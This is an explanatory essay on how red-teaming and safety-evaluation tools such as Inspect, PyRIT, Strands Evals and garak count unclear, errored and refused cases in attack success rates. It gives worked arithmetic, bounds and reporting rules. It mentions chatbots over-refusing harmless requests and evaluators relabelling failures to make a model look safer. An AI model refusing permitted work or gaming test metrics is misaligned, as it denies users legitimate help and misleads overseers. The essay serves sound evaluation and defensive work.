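Inspect has a separate label, NOANSWER, for empty responses and detected refusals. By default, Inspect converts this label to 0.0 before computing metrics, so refusals and wrong answers can't be told apart in the average. This matters most in capability tests.

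Cases where a test did not apply can be left out of the counts entirely. If a scorer returns nothing, Inspect records no score and does not add the case to the unscored count. UK AISI intends this for cases outside a scorer's scope, such as essay questions in a set that a code-testing scorer also processes. Suppose Model A's scorer returns nothing for the 50 not-applicable cases and an unscored result for the 90 unclear ones. Inspect will count 860 scored and 90 unscored cases, and only a user who knows that the test had 1,000 cases can tell that 50 are missing. Any cases with errors would also be missing, so the user has to count those separately.

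When a tester runs each case more than once, Inspect averages the runs of each case before counting unscored results, which can hide them. If a case has one correct run and one unscored run, it averages 1.0, and Inspect reports one scored case and no unscored ones. If a tester runs 100 cases five times each and the grader's output is unreadable in a random 10% of runs, about 50 verdicts are unreadable. But a case counts as unscored only if all five of its runs are unscored. That happens to one case in 100,000, so the reported count will almost certainly be zero. The log still contains the original results for each run. Averaging can also discard the reason codes if they differ between runs.

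Inspect includes tools that keep the labels. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes frequency(), which reports how often each label occurred, using the separate runs rather than their averages. Its output therefore includes "unclear" when a judge returns it as a label, but it leaves out unscored results because the proportions cover only scored runs. A related tool, categorical(), also lists labels that never occurred, so a reader can tell that "unclear" was available and the judge didn't use it.

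Some scorers return several values for each case, such as one for harm and one for refusal. If a value is missing, Inspect's aggregate() function stops with an error by default, so here the tester has to choose whether to skip the case or count it as zero.

The log viewer shows one headline number, whatever the tester calculates. By default this is the first metric of the first score, so the headline may be a plain accuracy figure even when the tester has built a table of labels. An empty result can also look like a real one, because the guide's sample code for a custom pass rate returns 0.0 when it receives no scores. If a tester adapted that code to measure attack success, a list with no verdicts could produce a rate of 0%, the best possible result.

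### PyRIT's undetermined attacks

Microsoft's PyRIT is a tool that attacks AI systems automatically. One version of its source code defines three outcomes for an attack: success, failure and undetermined. "Failure" refers to the attack, not the system it targets. Attacks are undetermined by default, so the label can cover both a conversation the judge couldn't decide and one that was never judged.

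PyRIT's list of outcomes has changed over time. Microsoft's *pyrit.orchestrator.OrchestratorResult* describes an older result type that had "error" and "unknown" as well as success and failure. DefectDojo's *PyRIT*, a guide to importing PyRIT's results into a program that tracks security problems, also includes "error" among its four outcomes. A user comparing old and new results should check that the labels still mean the same thing.

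PyRIT's analysis function, analyze_results, takes a list of attacks and returns statistics for the whole list and for each kind of attack. Microsoft's *pyrit.models.ScenarioResult* documents a second function, which returns the success rate as a percentage. Neither this document nor Microsoft's *pyrit analytics* gives the formula for the rate, so it is unclear whether undetermined attacks are in the denominator, and the two functions may treat them differently. A user can check by giving each function one success, one failure and one undetermined attack. A rate of 50% means the function excludes undetermined attacks, 33% means it counts them as failures, and 67% means it counts them as successes.

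The printed examples in Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* don't settle the question, but they reveal a different problem with the denominator. In this mode, PyRIT tries one technique after another on each harmful request and stops when one works. One example covers seven requests and reports 28 results with an overall success rate of 46%. The individual outcomes, which the same page lists, show where the 28 come from:

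| Kind of result | Results | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, with no technique | 7 | 1 | 14.3% |
| Single attempt with a technique | 14 | 6 | 42.9% |
| Overall outcome for a request, after all attempts | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |
| **All results together** | **28** | **13** | **46.4%** |

The total includes every successful attempt twice, once as an attempt and once as the overall outcome for its request, so the 46% is neither the share of attempts that worked nor the share of requests that PyRIT eventually got through. The 85.7% is the relevant figure for how the model holds up against a persistent attacker, though seven requests are far too few to rely on.

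None of these attacks was undetermined, so the success rate is the same whether successes are divided by all results or only by decided ones. The judge in this example only checked whether the model had refused and counted everything else as a success, which leaves no obvious place for a doubtful answer. The printed summary also has no line for undetermined attacks or errors, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether a run contained any.

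Evaluation software may leave crashes out of the completed results. According to Microsoft's *pyrit scenario*, PyRIT by default returns attacks that stopped because of an exception separately, as "incomplete objectives", so that the user can retry them.

DefectDojo sorts the outcomes differently because its users want a list of problems to fix. It imports successful attacks with high severity, undetermined ones with low severity so that a person will read the conversation, and errors as information only. It leaves out failed attacks, which is sensible for a worklist but means nobody can calculate a success rate from it. With 60 successes, 90 undetermined attacks and 800 failures, the list would have 150 entries, and 40% of them would be successes.

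### Strands Evals and attacks that stop early

Strands Evals, the testing kit for the Strands Agents framework, states in its headline result how many attacks were excluded. It runs each test case through one or more attack strategies, and a judge scores every conversation from 0 to 1. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* shows a sample with three cases and two strategies, which makes six attacks. Four of them (66.7%) breached the agent's defences. In a second sample, one of the six attacks ended in an error, and the headline reads "3 of 5 attacks breached (60.0%, 1 errored excluded)". From that line alone, a reader can work out that the breach rate over all six attacks is between 50.0% (3/6) and 66.7% (4/6).

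The label for each case is less informative, because Strands marks a case as an error only if every strategy failed to run. In the first sample, one case counts as a breach because a strategy called GOAT got through with a score of 0.30. In the second, the attack that failed to run was GOAT on that same case. The other strategy didn't get through, so Strands labels the case "ok".

Users who process the results with their own code can be misled by errors in two ways. First, every attack has a field called "passed", which is always true for an attack that ended in an error. In the second sample, counting the attacks that didn't pass would give 3 of 6, or 50%. Second, when results are grouped by strategy, the rate leaves out errors but the number of attacks includes them. For GOAT, the guide's sample code would print "0% defended" beside a count of three attacks, although only two produced a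 result.

Strands Agents sets the default breach threshold at 0.3, which counts partial compliance as a breach, and describes this choice as deliberately conservative. It suggests 0.7 for users who want to count only substantial compromise. At 0.7, the first sample would have 3 breaches out of 6 instead of 4.

Under the exclusion rule, an unfinished attack can raise the breach rate but never lower it. The attacker in these tests is also a language model, and it sometimes refuses to continue. The attack counts as a breach if the agent had already breached by then; otherwise, it counts as an error and is excluded from the rate.

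Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks. The attacker finishes 800 of them, and 160 breach. It stops the other 200 early, 20 of them after a breach. The 200 could enter the rate in several ways:

| Treatment of the 200 stopped attacks | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count those that breached, exclude the rest (Strands) | 180 / 820 | 22.0% |
| Exclude them all | 160 / 800 | 20.0% |
| Count them all by what had happened when they stopped | 180 / 1,000 | 18.0% |

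The last row is how Inspect's score_on_error would treat them if they had crashed.

To see the size of the bias in general, let *r* be the breach rate among finished attacks, *h* the share of attacks that stop early, and *s* the share of those that breached first. Strands reports

(r × (1 − h) + s × h) / (1 − h + s × h),

which exceeds *r* by

s × h × (1 − r) / (1 − h + s × h).

This difference is never negative, so the rule always gives a rate at least as high as excluding every stopped attack would. In the example, the difference is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.82, or about 2 percentage points. It grows quickly as more attacks stop early, even though the agent under test is no weaker. With the same *r* and *s*, the reported rate is 27.3% if half of the attacks stop early and 42.9% if four fifths do. If all of them stop early, the rate is 100%, provided that at least one breached before stopping.

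The reported 22.0% could be too high or too low as an estimate of what finished attacks would have achieved, depending on the 180 attacks that Strands drops. If the 200 stopped attacks were like the others, 20% of them, or 40, would have breached. Twenty already had, so only 20 of the remaining 180 would have followed, and the true rate would be 20.0%. In this case, the dropped attacks are less likely to breach than average because they exclude those that had already breached. But the attacker may refuse the most harmful objectives more often, and the agent may be weakest on those. If half of the 180 would have breached, the true rate is 27.0% and the reported one is too low.

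The rule is reasonable for finding weaknesses, since a breach is real whatever the attacker did next. For comparing agents, it would be better to calculate the rate from finished attacks only and list the early breaches next to it. A tester can also switch to an attacker model that refuses less, which Strands Agents recommends when refusals cause errors.

### What other tools leave out

garak, a scanner that looks for weaknesses in language models, removes outputs it can't score from the denominator and counts them under the name "nones". When it can score none of the outputs for one type of harmful request, garak's *Reporting* explains, the entry shows 0/0 and no score. That is better than 0%, which a reader would take for a result.

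*Understanding results*, from the agent software company Letta, describes two averages, one over the cases that the software attempted and one over all cases, with errors counted as zeros. If the two differ, errors affected the score. Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* divides harmful findings by the total number of attacks, so an attack without a usable verdict would lower the rate as much as a refusal does.

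Missing verdicts are harder to see once results leave the software that produced them. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l*, a database entry for a benchmark of attacks on chatbots, notes that unclear and empty verdicts were dropped, but its header describes the results as "100% observed".

### Before quoting a rate

The quickest check on any framework is to give it a few cases whose outcomes the user already knows. Five are enough to identify how it treats both unclear cases and errors: one successful attack, one resisted attack, one unclear case and two errors. Each combination of rules gives a different attack success rate:

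| | Errors excluded | Errors count as resisted | Errors count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unclear excluded** | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| **Unclear counts as resisted** | 33% | 20% | 60% |
| **Unclear counts as a success** | 67% | 40% | 80% |

The user should produce errors the way they are likely to occur, for example by cutting the connection to the grader, because a framework may treat a crashed agent and a crashed grader differently. Retries have to be off, or the errors may disappear before the framework calculates the rate. The user can also run one case several times and make one of the verdicts unreadable, to see whether the framework still reports the unreadable verdict after averaging.

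Such a test doesn't show what unit the framework counts, the score at which a partial success becomes a breach, or the software version. The user has to look for these in the settings or the log. The unit matters because a rate per attempt and a rate per request can differ by a factor of two, as in the PyRIT example. The version matters because a later release may have different outcomes or defaults.

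The last check is to subtract the number of cases in the denominator from the number the test was supposed to have, and look for the remaining cases in the log. If Model A's rate is 60 out of 860 and the test had 1,000 cases, the user should find 90 unclear cases and 50 where the test didn't apply. If the user can't find all 140, the rate isn't ready to quote.

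## One combined rate or separate counts: the arguments and the reporting rules

Model A's failure rate is 6.3%, 7.0% or 15.8%, depending on how the tester counts its 90 unclear cases. The tester can't decide what to publish by calculation alone, because the arguments for each choice are partly about who should bear the burden of proof.

### The burden of proof

The case for counting unclear verdicts as failures has three premises. A developer that releases a chatbot is claiming it is safe enough. The developer controls much of the evidence, since it decides what the system logs and can pay for better tests. And if the claim is wrong, other people suffer most of the harm. If all three hold, an unclear verdict shouldn't count in the developer's favour.

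The second premise is the weakest, because a developer can add detail to a log but can't fix a vague criterion or a judge that often declines to give a verdict. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much AI judges depend on the wording of their instructions, one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none of the same prompts. If two judges in a safety test differed this much, counting declined cases as failures could raise a chatbot's failure rate by 25 percentage points solely because of the choice of judge.

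Supporters can reply by narrowing the rule to unclear verdicts that the developer could have prevented, such as those caused by missing logs, and sending the rest to a second judge. They can also separate the approval decision from the measurement. A regulator may reasonably refuse to approve Model A because its failure rate could be as high as 15.8%, but a report that gives 15.8% as the failure rate presents the result of a rule about unclear verdicts as a measurement.

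*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, gives different reasons for scoring every non-answer as wrong. The rule keeps the denominator the same for all models, and it stops a model from raising its apparent accuracy by skipping hard questions. Only the second reason favours counting unclear cases as failures, since counting them as passes would also keep the denominator the same. The rule can also penalise accurate responses. When the researchers removed the pictures from some questions, a few responses from GPT-5 models correctly stated that the picture was missing. These scored zero, while a lucky guess would have scored a point.

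The argument for counting doubtful cases as passes is that a reported failure accuses a particular system of doing a particular wrong thing, so the tester should be able to show the breach. This suits a search for weaknesses, where an engineer will want to see each one before fixing it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* accepts that attacks on AI systems can be useful as proof that a weakness exists, even if they don't measure a rate.

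Subtracting the resulting rate from 100% gives a misleading safety figure. Model A's 6.3% becomes "93.7% of responses were safe", although the judge passed only 84.2% of them. The tester can avoid this by writing "at least 6.3% of applicable cases failed", which is true whether the unclear cases are passes or failures, provided that the judge's definite verdicts are right.

### Scoring only what the judge decided

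One argument for excluding unclear cases is that a verdict is a measurement, and nobody should invent one the judge didn't give. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on assessing biosecurity risks, calculates its pass rate only over runs that returned a valid decision, leaving out refusals and errors. It calculates refusal rates over all attempts, so readers can see how often the model or its provider declined.

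Reporting the pass rate and the refusal rate together is useful because they measure different things. However, a run that produced no output is excluded from the pass rate but counts as "not blocked" in the refusal rate, so a batch of empty runs would make refusals look rarer.

The main weakness of excluding unclear cases is that they are seldom a random subset. Exclusion is especially risky when the variable under study changes how often the judge answers. *JudgeSense* compares different wordings of the same instruction, and a new wording can make a judge decline items it would otherwise have judged. Comparing only the answered items would then compare two different sets. *JudgeSense* therefore reports worst-case bounds next to the estimate from answered items, and notes that the bounds are wide where refusals are common.

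A tester who excludes cases can answer part of this objection by reporting the coverage. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposed protocol for evaluating AI, uses two measures of an evaluator. Conditional performance is how well it did on the cases where it had enough evidence to decide. Operational performance is how often it gave a correct, usable result across all the cases where it was supposed to give one. The judge in the earlier example, which needed 90% confidence to decide, decided 700 of 1,000 cases and got 679 right, so its conditional performance is 97% and its operational performance is 67.9%. The protocol calls for both measures and warns of harm if people treat conditional results as guarantees about a system in use.

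One argument for reporting separate counts is that readers can calculate all three rates from them, but can't recover the counts from a single rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* proposes replacing the single pass or fail with a ledger that records whether the test ran, what the safety decision was, how much the test covered and what it showed about each hypothesis. Each headline claim appears beside the nearest claim that the evidence doesn't support. For Model A, "at least 6.3% failed" could appear beside "no more than 10% failed", which the data don't show.

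A buyer choosing between two chatbots may find separate counts unhelpful. Most readers given six counts will reduce them to one number anyway, and may do it badly. A tester can publish both a headline rate and the counts. Kassianik and colleagues count refused runs as failures in their main score for hacking challenges and report a refusal rate beside it, which gives readers a ranking and the information they need to question it.

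Better criteria may never make the extra labels unnecessary. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that noise and bias make many safety tests unreliable, but they also set out an opposing view. Language is ambiguous, and even very precise rules will probably miss some edge cases, so it may be a mistake to seek a fully objective measure. If this view is right, some doubt will always remain, which makes it more important to report how much there is.

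### Incentives

Each rule also creates incentives for some kinds of behaviour. The incentives described below are inferred from the arithmetic, not from a record of what developers or testers have done.

Exclusion rewards relabelling. Suppose a tester who wants Model A to look safer moves 20 of its 60 failures to another label:

| | Original labels | 20 failures become "unclear" | 20 failures become "not applicable" |
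|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with unclear cases excluded | 7.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Coverage | 90.5% | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Lower bound | 6.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Upper bound | 15.8% | 15.8% | 14.0% |

Moving the failures to either "unclear" or "not applicable" lowers the published rate by about a third. Moving them to "not applicable" also lowers the upper bound and barely affects coverage, while moving them to "unclear" leaves the upper bound unchanged and visibly reduces coverage. An auditor with limited time should therefore check the not-applicable cases first, and testers should have to give a reason for each one.

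Labels that depend on wording are easy to change. Kassianik and colleagues count a conversation turn as a refusal if the agent uses no tool and writes text that matches a list of phrases, such as apologies, or if the provider reports a content filter. They describe their text detector as a heuristic. An agent that declines in unusual words would count as an ordinary failure. This doesn't affect their main score, which also treats refusals as failures. But if refusals were excluded, a developer could change its model's score by changing how the model words them.

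Counting unclear verdicts as passes rewards vagueness and poor records. If half of Model A's 60 failures became unclear because the agent kept a less detailed log, its failure rate would fall from 6.3% to 3.2%. The MASK honesty test also rewards evasion, though that doesn't show that any developer trained a model to evade questions.

Counting "unclear" verdicts as failures has the advantage of giving developers a reason to keep better logs. It also gives them a reason to complain about judges who often answer "unclear", and that pressure may lead judges to guess instead.

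The rule also favours flat refusals, since they leave a judge no room for doubt. Beyer and colleagues contrast two requests that a cautious chatbot might refuse. Asking how to stab a balloon so that it pops is harmless, while asking for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, in order to learn the warning signs, is ambiguous. Refusing both does not lower the chatbot's safety score, but it makes the chatbot less useful. Beyer and colleagues recommend always testing safety together with overrefusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

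Testers who report separate counts can still be tempted to choose the headline figure after seeing the results. They can prevent this by fixing the formula for that figure beforehand.

### A release limit with three outcomes

A company deciding whether to release a model needs a yes or a no, even if the tester publishes separate counts. Suppose the company allows a failure rate of up to 10%. Model A is under the limit if the tester excludes unclear cases (7.0%) and over it if the tester counts them as failures (15.8%), so whoever chooses the counting rule after the test also decides whether the model passes.

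The company can instead commit to a rule before the test:

1. Accept the model if its upper bound is below 10%.
2. Reject it if its lower bound is above 10%.
3. Otherwise, adjudicate the unclear cases until one of the first two conditions holds.

Neither model gets an immediate answer, because the limit lies inside both ranges (6.3% to 15.8% for A, 8.4% to 10.5% for B). Ten per cent of 950 cases is 95, so the company accepts a model with at most 94 failures and rejects one with at least 96. The rule should also state what happens at exactly 95. The number of reviews needed follows by subtraction:

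| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures already found | 60 | 80 |
| Unclear cases | 90 | 20 |
| Unclear cases that must pass before the company accepts | 56 | 6 |
| Unclear cases that must fail before the company rejects | 36 | 16 |

Reviewers can stop as soon as they reach either number. Six reviews might be enough for Model B, but Model A needs at least 36. The random sample of 30 doesn't decide Model A's result either, since it gave an estimate of 10.1% with a range from 8.7% to 11.5%. If the other 60 cases fail at the same rate as the sample, Model A will have 96 failures, just enough for rejection.

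With a margin this small, reviewers shouldn't see the running total, because someone who knows that the next verdict will decide a product launch may read the response differently.

Some cases may remain unclear after a careful review. Suppose reviewers of Model B pass 4 cases, fail 14 and can't decide 2. The failure rate is then between 9.9% and 10.1%, and the company needs to have said beforehand who bears the burden of proof. The burden-of-proof argument fits best here, because the company is now deciding what to do rather than what happened. If the developer bears the burden, the company rejects the model.

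The discussion so far covers only the 950 cases in the test. A company that cares about future cases also has to account for sampling error, which adjudication can't remove. Even if all 20 of Model B's unclear cases passed, its failure rate would be 8.4%, plus or minus 1.8 points, so the top of the range would be 10.2%. With a failure rate of 8.4%, B would need about 1,190 applicable cases before the whole range fell below the limit. A rule that includes sampling error therefore needs a fourth outcome, which is to run more cases.

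A single limit also counts all breaches equally. Ten rude jokes would use up the same share of the 10% as ten sets of working instructions for a weapon. Separate limits for different degrees of harm fix this. Where the limit is zero, reviewers have to resolve every unclear case.

### A results table

A tester can put everything a reader needs for these calculations into one table. The reasons for missing verdicts and the adjudication of Model B are invented, like the other figures for the two models:

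| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases planned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Untested | 0 | 0 |
| Errors | 0 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 50 | 50 |
| Why not applicable | The disguise garbled the request | The same 50 requests |
| **Applicable cases (denominator)** | **950** | **950** |
| Fail | 60 | 80 |
| Pass | 800 | 850 |
| Unclear | 90 | 20 |
| Why unclear | 70 borderline, 20 cut off in the log | 15 borderline, 5 cut off in the log |
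| Coverage | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| **Bounds on the failure rate** | **6.3% to 15.8%** | **8.4% to 10.5%** |
| Bounds with 95% sampling error | 4.8% to 18.1% | 6.7% to 12.5% |
| Adjudication | 30 of 90 at random, 12 failed | All 20, 7 failed |
| Estimate after adjudication | 10.1% (8.7% to 11.5%) | 9.2% |
| Bounds after adjudication | 7.6% to 13.9% | 9.2% |
| Result under the 10% limit, these cases only | Review the other 60 | Accept |

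The counts for the six kinds of outcome add up to the number of planned cases, so a reader can check that no case is missing. Model B's estimate has no range because reviewers saw all of its unclear cases, though it would still need a sampling margin if used as a forecast. The table has no row for the rate with unclear cases excluded, but a reader can calculate it by dividing 60 by 860. A developer could print the whole table on one page of a system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests.

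When very few results are missing, one sentence is enough to account for them. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse biology requests, has 13,389 of a possible 13,395 results on its main benchmark. The researchers say the other six were lost to timeouts across three models and two prompts, and that they checked for a systematic pattern and found none. In the worst case, six missing results could change the overall refusal rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. They could matter more for a single prompt, since each prompt has only 95 trials and one may have lost as many as five.

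### When two attack success rates are comparable

Even complete tables can mislead if the tests being compared measured different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and the rates must measure them accurately (measurement validity).

One of its examples fails the first condition. Researchers had reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts, and a rival called GCG on 31%. But they allowed GCG one response per prompt, while Generation Exploitation produced 392 and used a model to pick the most promising one. If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

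1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

In a further experiment, repetition alone was enough to get harmful responses to most prompts. The paper's researchers sent each plain harmful prompt to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with no attack and a high setting for randomness. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged harmful. An earlier study of 17 attack methods reported 88% for its best attack on that model, but it used a different judge.

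Repeated attempts increase uncertainty in the same way. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts at each request, no attempt clearly succeeds, and the judge marks a random 1% of attempts unclear. The failure rate per attempt is then between 0% and 1%. But about 39% of requests will have at least one unclear attempt, so the failure rate per request could be from 0% to 39%. Beyer and colleagues point out a similar problem with wrong verdicts, since every extra attempt is another chance for the judge to report a breach by mistake. They recommend that people check the responses, particularly for attacks with many attempts.

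The second condition can fail even if both systems have the same judge. Let α be the true success rate. The rate a tester should expect to measure is

(share of breaches the judge catches × α) + (share of safe responses the judge wrongly flags × (1 − α)).

In the paper's example, attacks truly succeed half of the time on both systems:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
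| Breaches the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Safe responses the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| **Expected measured rate** | **46%** | **60%** |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, yet one looks 14 points worse. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem.

Judges in the paper's framework can only answer that an attack succeeded or did not. Allowing "unclear" creates another way for the same judge to treat two systems differently. Suppose 10% of responses from each system are breaches, and the judge is always right when it decides. It leaves 5% of safe responses unclear for both, but it can't decide 40% of the first system's breaches and only 10% of the second's. Out of 1,000 cases each, the counts are

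First system: 60 fail, 855 pass, 85 unclear

Second system: 90 fail, 855 pass, 55 unclear.

Excluding the unclear cases gives rates of 6.6% and 9.5%, so the first system looks safer although the true rates are equal. The bounds are 6.0% to 14.5% for the first system and 9.0% to 14.5% for the second. Both ranges contain the true rate, and they overlap, so they do not support ranking the systems.

In practice, judges' biases vary by system and by attack. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. They suggest that anyone who publishes a new attack or defence should have people check the judge's verdicts on about 100 responses. That is enough to detect a large bias, but if 10 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so a small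 difference between two systems could go unnoticed.

Prompts can also cause unclear and not-applicable verdicts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from the study of 17 attacks. Complying would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. The two acceptable prompts are not applicable because they don't ask for anything harmful, and the seven borderline prompts are likely to produce unclear verdicts. The original study reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

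Beyer and colleagues would reduce such doubt by using only content that most or all developers consider harmful. This makes models easier to compare, but it leaves out the situations in which developers disagree. DualChem, a newer chemistry test, takes the opposite approach. Its 600 questions are realistic, and their answers could serve good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In such a test, unclear verdicts may be part of the result, and removing them would defeat much of the test's purpose.

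### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices, mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments until 31 March, and the international guide that followed in July still cited the initial draft.

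NIST AI 800-3, a separate report, applies more elaborate statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and finds that these statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely. They help with sampling error but not with unclear verdicts.

NIST has since moved on to studies of uplift, meaning how much better people can do something with an AI system's help than without it. In November, NIST opened a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. These studies have human participants, who may drop out, so researchers will face the same choice as researchers who lose touch with participants in stop-smoking trials.

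The July guide comes from the NAAIMES network. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* contains several recommendations that bear on missing verdicts:

- Keep full logs of what the tested model did and of how the judge reached its verdicts.
- Record whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempt to get around them.
- Check an AI judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.
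- Read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, to find formatting errors and subtle refusals, and sort the failures into categories.
- Report the uncertainty of the results.

NAAIMES also describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators writing and approving the planned experiments, and even a draft report, before they start working with the model. A release limit and a counting rule would fit in such a plan.

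The NAAIMES guide's sections on choosing, running and debugging an evaluation don't state whether an unreadable answer or an undecided verdict stays in the denominator. They have no equivalent of the item on indeterminate results in STARD, the medical checklist. This is partly because the guide doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, including automated tests of refusal, or tests of how a model tends to behave, so most tests that report an attack success rate are outside its scope. It also doesn't cover the interpretation of results.

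NAAIMES also advises evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model they compare. This is necessary but not enough, as the example of the 46% and 60% rates shows. An evaluator who follows the rest of the guide will have the logs and failure categories needed to fill in a table like the one for Models A and B, but the guide doesn't explain how to choose the denominator.
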